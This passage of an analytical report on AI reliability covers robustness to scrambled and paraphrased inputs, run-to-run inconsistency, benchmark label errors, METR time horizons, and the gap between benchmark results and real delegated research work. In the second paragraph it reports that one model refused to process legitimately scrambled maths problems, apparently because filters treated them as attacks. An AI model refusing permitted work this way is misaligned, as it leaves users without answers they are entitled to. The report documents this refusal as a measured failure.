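In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested newer models under much harsher changes. They used 13 methods to scramble the text of problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult US school mathematics competition. Some versions reverse the words, mix two problems together or write the text up and down the columns of a grid. The prompt explains how to undo the scrambling, and the numbers and answers stay the same. On average, GPT-5.4 lost 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%,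 while the open-weight models lost up to 54%. Part of the loss reflects the extra work of unscrambling, which a person would need pen and paper to do.

Here too, the averages obscure some large failures. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when it ran up and down the columns. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% on average, mostly because it refused to process the scrambled text. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambling as an attack. A customer would still get no answer, but if they are right, the fix is to improve the filter rather than the model's reasoning.

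Ordinary changes to a self-contained question, such as a paraphrase, a typing error or an irrelevant sentence, probably lower a leading 2026 model's score by zero to three points. This estimate is based on the small losses of o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are older and weaker, and on GPT-5.4's 3% loss under scrambling. Changing the information an agent works from seems to lower scores more. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5.6-Sol lost about five points on professional tasks, and most other models lost far more.

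Paraphrasing raised o4-mini's error rate from 2.0% to about 3.5%, or 1.75 times. If unusual requests made up 2% of traffic, they would cause most failures only if their error rate were more than 49 times that of ordinary requests, which is far above the increase seen here.

The estimate of zero to three points is tentative. None of these experiments includes GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Neither Golsefid nor Golikov and colleagues report confidence intervals for these losses, and with only 100 underlying questions, o4-mini's measured loss of 1.5 points could easily be due to chance. Nearly all the evidence on newer models comes from mathematics and logic, where companies train their models heavily and answers are easy to check. The medical results suggest that losses can be much larger in other fields, but the models in that study are more than a year and a half old.

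## Whether the remaining failures come from changed inputs or from inconsistency on the same input

Barker and colleagues could not tell how much of GPT-OSS's loss came from the new numbers, because the model might also have failed on a second run of the original questions. Such a failure would show inconsistency rather than a lack of robustness, since the input has not changed. Researchers have to measure the two separately to know how much harm distribution shift does.

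### Two agents with the same average accuracy

Suppose two agents each complete 80% of tasks on average. Agent A always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the others. Agent B has an 80% chance of success on every task, independently on each run.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Success on all five runs of a task (pass^5) | 80% | 33% |
| Success on at least one of five runs (pass@5) | 80% | 99.97% |
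| Success on most of five runs | 80% | 94% |
| Success on a rerun after a failure | 0% | 80% |

If s(x) is the chance of success on task x, then

pass^k = E[s(x)^k],

which equals average accuracy when k is 1. For agent B, pass^5 is 0.8⁵, or 33%.

Running A again doesn't improve its success rate, but running B five times and taking the most common answer raises its success rate to 94%. This works for answering questions, but not when each run takes an action, such as issuing a refund. Pan and colleagues also point to experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so calculations that treat their failures as independent can overestimate the success rate.

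Inconsistency can also look like a loss of robustness. If a tester runs each task once as written and once paraphrased, B will solve the original and fail the paraphrase on 16% of tasks, and do the reverse on another 16%, even if the wording makes no difference. Only lower average accuracy on the paraphrases, preferably measured over several runs, is evidence that paraphrasing did harm.

### The Princeton experiment

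The Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues measures both properties in the same agents. It tests 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. One, GAIA, has 165 questions that an assistant answers by browsing the web, reading files and running code. People typically get more than 90% right. The other is the cleaned set of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent changes bookings and issues refunds for a simulated customer.

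The researchers ran each task five times without changing it. Where they could, they set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. Outcomes still varied, partly because rounding errors depend on what else the provider's computers are processing.

They then changed one thing at a time. For the first test, GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In the second, each call to the agent's tools had a 20% chance of triggering a simulated fault, such as a timeout or a server error. In the third, they changed data formats and the names of tool settings, so that "flight_number" became "flightNumber" and 14:00 became 2:00 PM.

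For a task on which the agent succeeds in a share p̂ of its runs, the consistency score is (2p̂ − 1)², and

outcome consistency = the average of (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks.

The score is 1 if every run has the same outcome and 0 if the outcomes split evenly. Robustness is a ratio:

robustness = accuracy under the change ÷ ordinary accuracy, with a maximum of 1.

Because the ratio compares averages over many attempts, random inconsistency mostly cancels out.

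The consistency score is harder to interpret. A task that succeeds in four out of five runs scores only 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04, so a middling score can make an agent seem less consistent than it is. Small samples inflate the score. Agent B's true score is 0.36, but five runs of each task would give about 0.49 on average, because some tasks would succeed five times by luck. The formula also gives a high score to an agent that fails every time.

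Because of an error, the formula in the study's first version gave zero to any task whose five runs did not all agree, so the scores simply measured the share of tasks on which every run had the same outcome. Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* still lists those scores, which range from 31% to 77% across 13 models. Even the most consistent agent had mixed outcomes on nearly a quarter of the tasks.

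### Results for all 15 models

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the corrected results. These are averages over the two benchmarks:

| Measure | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Robustness to faults | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed formats | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to paraphrase | 0.76 | 0.96 |
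| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |

When faults occurred, 12 of the 15 models kept at least 95% of their accuracy. Paraphrases did more damage, and the average model lost 14% of its accuracy. The model with the lowest outcome consistency was also the most robust to paraphrase, which suggests that the two properties are at least partly separate.

A 14% loss is much larger than the zero to three points estimated above for leading models on self-contained questions, partly because the Princeton average includes weak and old models. Rabanser and colleagues also found that the same rewording hurt performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different web search, and each later step builds on that mistake. τ-bench's airline tasks allow few valid actions, so a small misreading is less likely to lead to further errors.

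Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so they vary more between runs. Agents also tended to take similar kinds of actions in each run, but in different orders. This makes their work harder to audit, though it does not necessarily cause failures.

### Where the gain in reliability came from

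Overall reliability averages an agent's scores for consistency, robustness and predictability (how well its stated confidence matches its success). Rabanser and colleagues found small gains in reliability over 24 months, and these were larger on τ-bench than on GAIA. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

On τ-bench, overall reliability rose from 0.70 for Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model in the study, to 0.89 for GPT-5.5. More than four fifths of that gain came from predictability, which went from 0.38 to 0.84. Consistency contributed most of the rest, and robustness hardly changed because it was already close to 1.

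Even the gain in predictability may owe little to better self-knowledge. The predictability score is

1 − the average of (confidence − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Imagine an agent that always says it is 90% confident. At Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy of 20.5% it would score 0.35, and at GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% it would score 0.83. Those scores are very close to the real ones, so most of the improvement could have come from agents that remained equally confident while succeeding more often. Rabanser and colleagues themselves describe all the agents as severely overconfident on τ-bench, with modest improvement only in newer Claude models.

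GPT-5.5's confidence scores separated its successes from its failures better than Claude 3 Haiku's did. The chance that a success received a higher score than a failure was 72% for GPT-5.5 and 41% for Claude 3 Haiku, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. On GAIA, by contrast, newer models' confidence came closer to their average success rate but was not noticeably better at predicting which questions they would get wrong.

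### How many failures come from inconsistency

The published scores are detailed enough to work out how often three of the models both passed and failed the same τ-bench task. The table uses Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the equivalent pages for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Rabanser and colleagues describe five runs per task, but these scores fit three runs. For example, 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 attempts, the total for three runs per task. Five runs would make 130 attempts, and no whole number of successes in 130 gives 79.5%. Some entries are ranges because more than one combination of results fits the scores.

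| Model | Accuracy | Tasks solved on every run | Tasks solved on some runs | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 20.5% | 1–3 | 7 | 16–18 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 60.3% | 12–13 | 6 | 7–8 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 79.5% | 18–19 | 5 | 2–3 |

From Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, the number of tasks that the model never solved fell sharply, while the number with mixed results barely changed. Inconsistency therefore accounts for a larger share of the failures. Of Claude 3 Haiku's 62 failed attempts, between 8 and 14 were on tasks that it solved on another run. Of GPT-5.5's 16 failed attempts, between 7 and 10 were on such tasks, or roughly half. This resembles the argument that unusual inputs cause most of the remaining failures as ordinary errors disappear, except that here the input is the same on every run.

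Making GPT-5.5 more consistent would not necessarily make it more accurate. If it always produced its more common outcome on each task, it would solve 19 or 21 of the 26 tasks (73% or 81%). To gain much accuracy, it would have to succeed every time on the tasks it now solves only sometimes, which would raise its accuracy to between 88% and 92%.

A similar calculation puts inconsistency and altered inputs on the same scale. The chance that a run fails and a rerun succeeds is s(1 − s) for a task with success rate s. With K runs per task, the average over all tasks is approximately

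(1 − outcome consistency)/4 × K/(K − 1),

where the last factor corrects for the small number of runs. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives its accuracy on GAIA as 62.8%, and its averages over both benchmarks imply an outcome consistency there of about 0.59. The results below are per 100 tasks. The ranges in the GAIA column allow for either three or five runs, and for rounding in the published scores.

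| GPT-5.5's failures per 100 tasks | τ-bench | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered task, rerun also fails | 14 | 22–24 |
| Unaltered task, rerun succeeds | 6 | 13–15 |
| Extra failures after paraphrasing | 0 | about 6 |
| Extra failures after a change of format | 6 | 2–3 |
| Extra failures when faults occur | 0 | 0 |

On GAIA, GPT-5.5 fails about 37 of 100 tasks before anyone changes anything, and paraphrasing adds about six more. Inconsistency alone accounts for at least twice as many failures as paraphrasing does. The last three rows also assume that every task is altered. If a format changed on only one task in ten, the extra failures would fall to a tenth, whereas inconsistency can affect any task. (Paraphrase is a less hypothetical change, since real users rarely write in a benchmark's wording.)

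This is evidence against the claim that agents fail mainly because of shift away from test conditions, at least when the shift is mild. It is weaker evidence about shift from the training data. GPT-5.5 may fail some GAIA questions every time because nothing in its training resembled them. Inconsistency might have the same cause, if the tasks a model completes only some of the time are the unfamiliar ones.

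Researchers could test that explanation by running familiar and unfamiliar versions of the same task several times each and comparing how consistent the results are. Rabanser and colleagues compared difficulty levels on GAIA and found that some models became more consistent on harder questions while others became less so. Difficulty is also a poor substitute for unfamiliarity. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) comes closer to this test because it varies the number of runs, how much the task is altered and the rate of faults together, though it tested older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

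### How mild the changes were

The near-perfect scores for faults are less impressive than they look because, according to the published pseudocode, most faults never reached the agent. When a call triggered a fault, the software first retried it up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. The agent therefore saw only 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of faults. Since 20% of calls triggered a fault, the agent saw a failure on about 2% of calls. An agent that made ten calls would have had about an 81% chance of seeing no failure.

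The format changes were also mild, because they left the meaning of the data intact. Rabanser and colleagues say that the test did not cover larger changes, such as a restructured database or a new version of a tool. An agent that can read a date in a new format may still fail when the date is missing. When Xu and colleagues made an agent's information incomplete or wrong, the average model lost more than a fifth of its score.

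The paraphrases, on the other hand, may have changed the meaning of some prompts. The study describes only two automatic filters, one for stray formatting and one for texts shorter than ten characters, and neither can detect a change of meaning. A reader of the research group's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, noticed that one published example turned three checked bags into "three total", which could reasonably lead an agent to book something different. The example comes from a stronger setting than the one used for the main results, but similar errors in the main set would make models look more sensitive to wording than they are.

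The small number of tasks on τ-bench also makes its results uncertain. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% has a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 13 or 14 points, because the three runs of a task are not independent evidence about other tasks. Its six-point drop after the format change could easily be chance. GPT-5.2's drop after paraphrasing is no more certain, at 47 successes to 41 if the number of attempts was the same. The pattern across 15 models is more trustworthy than any one model's score.

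Rabanser and colleagues also used only one agent program for each benchmark, and faults in that program can be mistaken for faults in the model. In the first version of the study, the GAIA program lacked a software component, so it failed every task with a spreadsheet in one common format. Even a highly skilled model would have failed those tasks on every run. The program also let agents find some of the answers in a file on the same computer or on websites with copies of the benchmark. The final version fixed these problems.

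### Errors in the answer key

A wrong answer key has the same effect as the missing component, because a model that answers correctly every time will appear to fail every time. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.2 scored 51.6% on the full τ-bench set, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)*, and 67.7% after the 24 faulty tasks were removed. If both scores come from the same runs, the model scored 34% on the faulty tasks. Its confidence also matched its results better without those tasks, because it no longer lost credit for being sure of correct answers that the key marked wrong.

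In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in 15 older benchmarks, most of which developers regarded as saturated. They gave the questions to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected errors in the answer key and removed ambiguous or contradictory questions, such as one that mentioned ten cattle stalls and then twenty. This method misses any faulty question on which every model agrees with the key, so the true number of errors may be higher.

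On eight of the 14 text benchmarks, faulty questions or answers caused more than half of the models' apparent mistakes. On SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, the average model made 18.8 mistakes before the cleaning and 4.3 after. On GSM8K, the average fell from 10.1 to 5.2. A model that scores 95% on an uncleaned benchmark like these could therefore be right almost every time, or could still make real mistakes on easy questions.

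Label errors can also make the relative effect of distribution shift look smaller than it is. Suppose a model appears to fail 5% of ordinary questions and 7% of altered ones, a 1.4-fold increase. If half of the ordinary failures come from wrong answer keys, and the altered questions inherit the same errors, the real failure rates are 2.5% and 4.5%, a 1.8-fold increase.

Even after cleaning, almost every model made mistakes on almost every benchmark, apart from the simplest arithmetic. OpenAI's o1, the most reliable, had an average error rate of 0.75% at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 11.09% for Mistral Small, the least reliable. More capable models were generally more reliable, which fits the view that these failures decline as models improve overall. The models all date from January 2025 or earlier, so today's leading models probably make fewer mistakes.

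Some of the mistakes followed patterns that neither altered wording nor random variation explains. When asked which of two events happened second, three models chose the first event more than 85% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up quotients that were already whole numbers. In one problem, 4,422 students needed six-seat buses, and the model correctly calculated 737, then added another because a bus can't be divided. On similar problems whose answer was a prime number, it made this error 20% of the time. The questions are short and ordinary, and a tester who only varied the names or reran the same few examples could easily miss these patterns.

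## How long a task models can finish dependably, on tests and in real work

Most of the questions that Vendrow and colleagues checked take a person only a few minutes. Organisations would like agents to do work that takes hours or days, but an agent has more chances to go wrong on a longer task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, and the model is usually several times faster.

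### How METR measures time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of their successful times. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve of this form:

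log-odds of success = b × log(T₅₀ / t).

Here t is the length of the task, T₅₀ is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve falls to 80%. Each task must be one connected piece of work, such as debugging a system in which every repair reveals another fault, so a thousand separate one-hour problems count as one-hour tasks.

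In March 2025 the longest 50% horizon was about an hour. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, roughly half the seven months METR had estimated for 2019 to 2025.

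Models' horizons are much shorter at 80% success than at 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in early 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes. If the ratio is similar for the newest models, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of about five to seven hours.

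On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every task of that length. An organisation that could recognise in advance the tasks a model always completes could safely hand those over, even if they were as long as the horizon or longer.

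The exact number of hours is uncertain. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours in its January 2026 set, and used estimates for the others. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model had solved nearly all the test's tasks. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours on that set were unreliable, so it needed harder tasks.

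The trend is more dependable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%.

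### What a 50% horizon implies at stricter levels

The payment task described earlier needed 99% accuracy before a bank could let a model do it unsupervised. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. Anyone who wants a 99% horizon has to extrapolate from a curve.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the simplest curve in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in each minute of human work that a task contains. Its success rate then halves with every additional T₅₀, like a radioactive substance with a half-life:

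success rate = 2^(−t/T₅₀).

The horizon at a stricter success rate p is T₅₀ × ln(p)/ln(0.5), where T₅₀ is the length of task an agent finishes half the time. Ord reasoned that a long task consists of many steps, and an agent that can't recover from mistakes has to get all of them right. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work then has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

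Ord withdrew the constant rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull curve. This adds one parameter, k:

success rate = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^k).

The agent's failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Adding a parameter to a curve never worsens its best fit, so a better fit alone would have proved little. Ord was convinced because k was significantly below 1 for every model, at around 0.6.

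Applied to a 27-hour horizon, the two curves give these illustrative results:

| Required success rate | Constant failure rate | Weibull curve, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 70 minutes |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 84 seconds |

METR has not measured any of the values below the first row. The choice of curve matters little to someone who checks the work and can tolerate one failure in five, but for the bank it determines whether the model can handle a short investigation or only a single lookup.

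Hamilton also compared the Weibull curve with METR's, which fitted the data slightly better. The two agree over most of the range, but the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only one twentieth as long. By that ratio, the 84-second horizon would be about 28 minutes on METR's curve. Ord slightly favours the Weibull curve as more plausible before seeing the data, but concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

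Results on short tasks don't settle whether a constant failure rate or the Weibull curve fits better. According to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 98% of the time on 82 tasks of up to four minutes and 94% of the time on tasks of 16 minutes to 1.1 hours. With a 12-hour horizon, a constant failure rate predicts at least 99.6% on the first group and 94–98% on the second, while the Weibull curve predicts at least 97% and 85–93%. The Weibull curve is closer on the shorter tasks and the constant rate is closer on the longer ones, but one or two faulty tasks among the 82 could explain the 2% of failures in the first group.

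The time a task takes people may also be a poor guide to its difficulty for models in this range. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models barely changed between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. For the same reason, an organisation can't expect to gain much reliability by cutting a half-hour task down to five minutes.

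The failure rate can fall even if agents don't get more careful as they work. Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of people with different constant failure rates would produce the same pattern, and the same arithmetic applies to a mixture of tasks. If a model can't do some tasks at all, those failures lower its success rate even at short lengths, while tasks that are easy for it raise the rate at long ones. GPT-5's results, with a third of tasks always solved and a third never solved, look like such a mixture. In that case, dependable use is limited partly because nobody can tell which tasks belong to which third, and task length matters less.

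People's success declines even more gradually, with k at about 0.37. If a person and an agent had the same 50% horizon, the person would succeed on 31% of tasks four times as long as that horizon and the agent on 20%. On tasks a hundredth as long as the horizon, the person would succeed on 88% and the agent on 96%. The human figures come from contractors working fast on unfamiliar material, so they probably understate how dependable an employee is. Even so, they suggest that few people would meet a 99% standard under test conditions.

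Strict horizons may grow as fast as lenient ones. In METR's original study, the 50% and 80% horizons doubled every 212 and 213 days, respectively, and METR expects higher levels to follow the same trend. If all of them now double every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would reach 27 hours in about 22 months under a constant failure rate, or in about three years under the Weibull curve. The delay is substantial but doesn't suggest a permanent barrier.

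### From test tasks to real work

All of these horizons are for METR's tasks, and moving from those tasks to a company's own work is itself a distribution shift. METR notes that its tasks are self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check, while real work often depends on earlier conversations, familiarity with a code base and cooperation with other people. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance was substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it.

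Two companies have published evidence from their own research departments, where the work is close to METR's in subject. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A second OpenAI report with the same title, from 18 November, gives more modest results for the everyday tasks that researchers delegate. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without help 46% of the time, up from 23% in March.

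*OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of ... research tasks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

A model with a 27-hour horizon should do much better than 46% if delegated work resembled METR's tests. On a three-hour task, the constant rate predicts 93% success and the Weibull curve predicts 83%. OpenAI's researchers may have been using a weaker model, but even with a 12-hour horizon the predictions are 84% and 74%. The shortfall is therefore between 28 and 47 percentage points, depending on the horizon and the curve.

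OpenAI's figures have their own weaknesses. In the September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have taken. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If the 46% comes from the same procedure, and one task in five had an uncertain outcome, the true rate could be from 37% to 57%.

Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data involved at least one human intervention. METR's agents work without help, so the unassisted rate is the right one to compare with its tests. But those agents also start with complete instructions. A researcher who interrupts an agent to mention a file it didn't know about is supplying information that a METR task would have included from the start.

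Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Some components are becoming automated, but people remain involved. The Gemini 4 Argon model card also gives figures on Google staff's use of agents, which can be compared with OpenAI's.

### Naam's comparison

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), technology writer Ramez Naam put OpenAI's and Google's figures on the same scale as METR's. He estimated the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside each company and compared it with the length that benchmarks would predict for the same models. The benchmark-based length was 33 times his estimate for OpenAI and 41 times his estimate for Google.

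Naam made a second comparison, using the best model available from any company on 1 September. That model's benchmark-based horizon was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google.

The 26.7 hours is not equivalent to METR's 27 hours, because Naam is comparing horizons at 80% success and METR's figure is for 50%. A model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of only about four to nine hours at 80%, so the second comparison probably exaggerates the gap for models that METR has tested. The first comparison is more plausible, because if its ratio of 33 is also based on OpenAI's 12 minutes, the benchmark-based horizon was about 6.6 hours, well within the four-to-nine-hour range.

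Ratios of horizons also make the gap look larger than it would to a user. The 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, roughly a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. At 80%, the gap is 33-fold. The gap is larger at 80% because success inside OpenAI depends less on task length than it does on METR's tests. Agents there fail some very short tasks and complete some long ones. When success varies so little with length, a small change in the success rate changes the horizon a lot.

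Naam concludes that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolated benchmarks did. The results on longer tasks are less clear. If the 46% describes October, the rise from 23% in March implies that the horizon doubled every 4.6 months under the Weibull curve, or every 7.6 months under the constant rate. The horizon on real work was probably growing more slowly than METR's, which doubled every 3.6 months, but not slowly enough to suggest that progress on tests fails to carry over.

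### Objections to the comparison

Naam's benchmark-based horizons are estimates. METR has not tested every model, so Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, into METR horizons. A small error in the conversion can produce a large error in the estimated hours, especially for models beyond the range where METR's older tasks were reliable. Fithian also found that equal multiples of human time don't represent equal steps in difficulty, which adds to the problem.

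Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That would weaken the comparison with the best model from any company, because the benchmark score and the internal results would belong to different models. Such a lead wouldn't affect the ratios of 33 and 41, for which Naam matched the models.

A more serious problem is that some delegated tasks may be impossible. A researcher can ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or to make an unworkable idea work. METR's tasks, by contrast, are mostly ones that somebody has completed. Even a few impossible tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If 10% of tasks are impossible, an agent must complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if 20% are impossible, it must complete all the others.

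A model with a 27-hour horizon and a Weibull curve has an 80% horizon of 4.1 hours if every task is possible, 1.4 hours if 10% are impossible, and 12 minutes if 17% are. Impossible tasks could therefore explain the whole gap at 80%, but they can't easily explain the results on longer tasks as well. With 17% of tasks impossible, the model should still complete 69% of three-hour tasks, whereas OpenAI's agents completed 46%. About 45% of those tasks would have to be impossible to bring the model down to that figure.

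Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, which can bias the success rate in either direction. If they delegate only tasks they expect an agent to complete, the agent looks more capable than it is. But as agents improve, people give them harder and vaguer tasks, so the success rate on delegated tasks will rise more slowly than it would on a fixed set of tasks. OpenAI reports that its researchers have been delegating higher-level and longer work over the course of 2026.

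METR and OpenAI may also count hours differently. METR times people who are new to a task, and compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. An estimate for a task inside OpenAI may instead be for a researcher who already knows the code. If that researcher would need a third of a newcomer's time, a four-hour task on METR's scale would take 80 minutes on OpenAI's, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to 11-fold without any change in what the agent can do.

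### Tasks that require judgement

METR's November update also includes tasks without a checkable answer, which are closer to the parts of research that people still do themselves. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two. In the first, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In the second, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

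Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the Princeton study of agent reliability, welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. Karpathy's account of uneven training would predict this, since the value of a research direction may take months to appear, so nobody can quickly check whether it was a good choice. But the shortfall isn't clearly a failure of robustness, because nobody has shown that the models could design a useful evaluation under more familiar conditions and lost that ability when the conditions changed.

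### How much of the gap is a lack of robustness

The whole difference between METR's tests and delegated work is distribution shift by definition, because a user who relied on the test results would expect too much. Only part of that difference is due to a lack of robustness. A robust model should cope with an unfamiliar internal tool, but missing requirements, impossible requests and harder problems can cause failures however robust the model is.

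Comparing types of work gives a rough limit on how much of the shortfall comes from unfamiliar systems. Agents that check training runs and agents that write inference code both work inside OpenAI's private systems, which differ from public software in similar ways. The agents that check training runs fail only 21% of the time. If unfamiliar systems lower the success rate by the same number of percentage points on every type of task, they lower it by at most 21 points. With a 27-hour horizon, the total shortfall on three-hour tasks is 37 to 47 points, so unfamiliar systems would explain at most about half of it. Their real share is probably smaller, because some of the failed checks must have other causes.

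This limit depends on a questionable assumption. Unfamiliarity could hurt models more when they write inference code, which may require much more knowledge of OpenAI's private software than watching a training run does. Checking a training run may also take less time than writing inference code. Still, the pattern fits Epoch AI's tests of staff work, where Hong found that no model met the employee standard even on tasks with ordinary inputs. Harder and vaguer work seems to explain more of the gap than unfamiliar surroundings do.

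OpenAI could test this with the paired method suggested earlier for freelance projects. It could take a random sample of delegated tasks that its agents failed, discard the impossible ones, and have a researcher write out the missing requirements without simplifying the work. If the agents then succeeded in the same private systems, vague instructions had caused the failures. If they still failed, researchers could move the tasks into standard public software. Success there would be evidence that the agents had the skill but could not use it in an unfamiliar setting.

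## Which kinds of shift matter most in deployment

Vague instructions and unfamiliar software are only two of the differences between a test and real use. People also write in other languages, ask about events that happened after the model's training, change their minds halfway through a task, and sometimes attack the system. An organisation that can't work on all of these at once needs to know which do the most damage. As a rough guide,

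harm = frequency × extra failure rate × share of failures unnoticed × cost of an unnoticed failure.

Suppose that 40% of requests contain typing errors, which raise the failure rate on those requests by one percentage point, and that 1% are in a language the model handles badly, which raises it by 20 points. Per 1,000 requests, the typing errors cause four extra failures and the language causes two. If users catch 90% of the failures caused by typing errors but only 20% of those caused by the language, they miss 0.4 and 1.6 failures respectively. The language then does more harm, unless its failures are much less serious.

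Researchers have mostly measured the second factor. For the others an organisation usually has to rely on judgement or its own records.

### New users, places and months

A deployed model's users and their requests change constantly. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) studies this with a framework called LENS. It draws on WildChat, a collection of a million requests that people sent to OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024 in exchange for free access. Seegmiller and Preum kept the opening messages of conversations classified as English and divided them into 12 successive periods, into eight groups of users according to when they started and how often they wrote, and into nine places such as California, Moscow and Tokyo.

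They then created 192 settings, each with a model fine-tuned on one set of requests and tested on another. They fine-tuned three base models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, separately on each of 27 sets of requests, producing 81 models. For each setting, they also fine-tuned a second model on requests like those in the test, such as Tokyo requests for a Tokyo test. Both models answered the same 100 requests, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

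| What changed | Model trained on other data loses | Wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The study's headline figure, an average loss of 73%, is the mean of the first column. It measures only how often one model's answer beat another's, not how far accuracy fell. If two models' answers scored 80 and 81 out of 100 on every request, the first model would lose every comparison, though few users would notice any difference. The figure therefore doesn't show how many more requests would fail.

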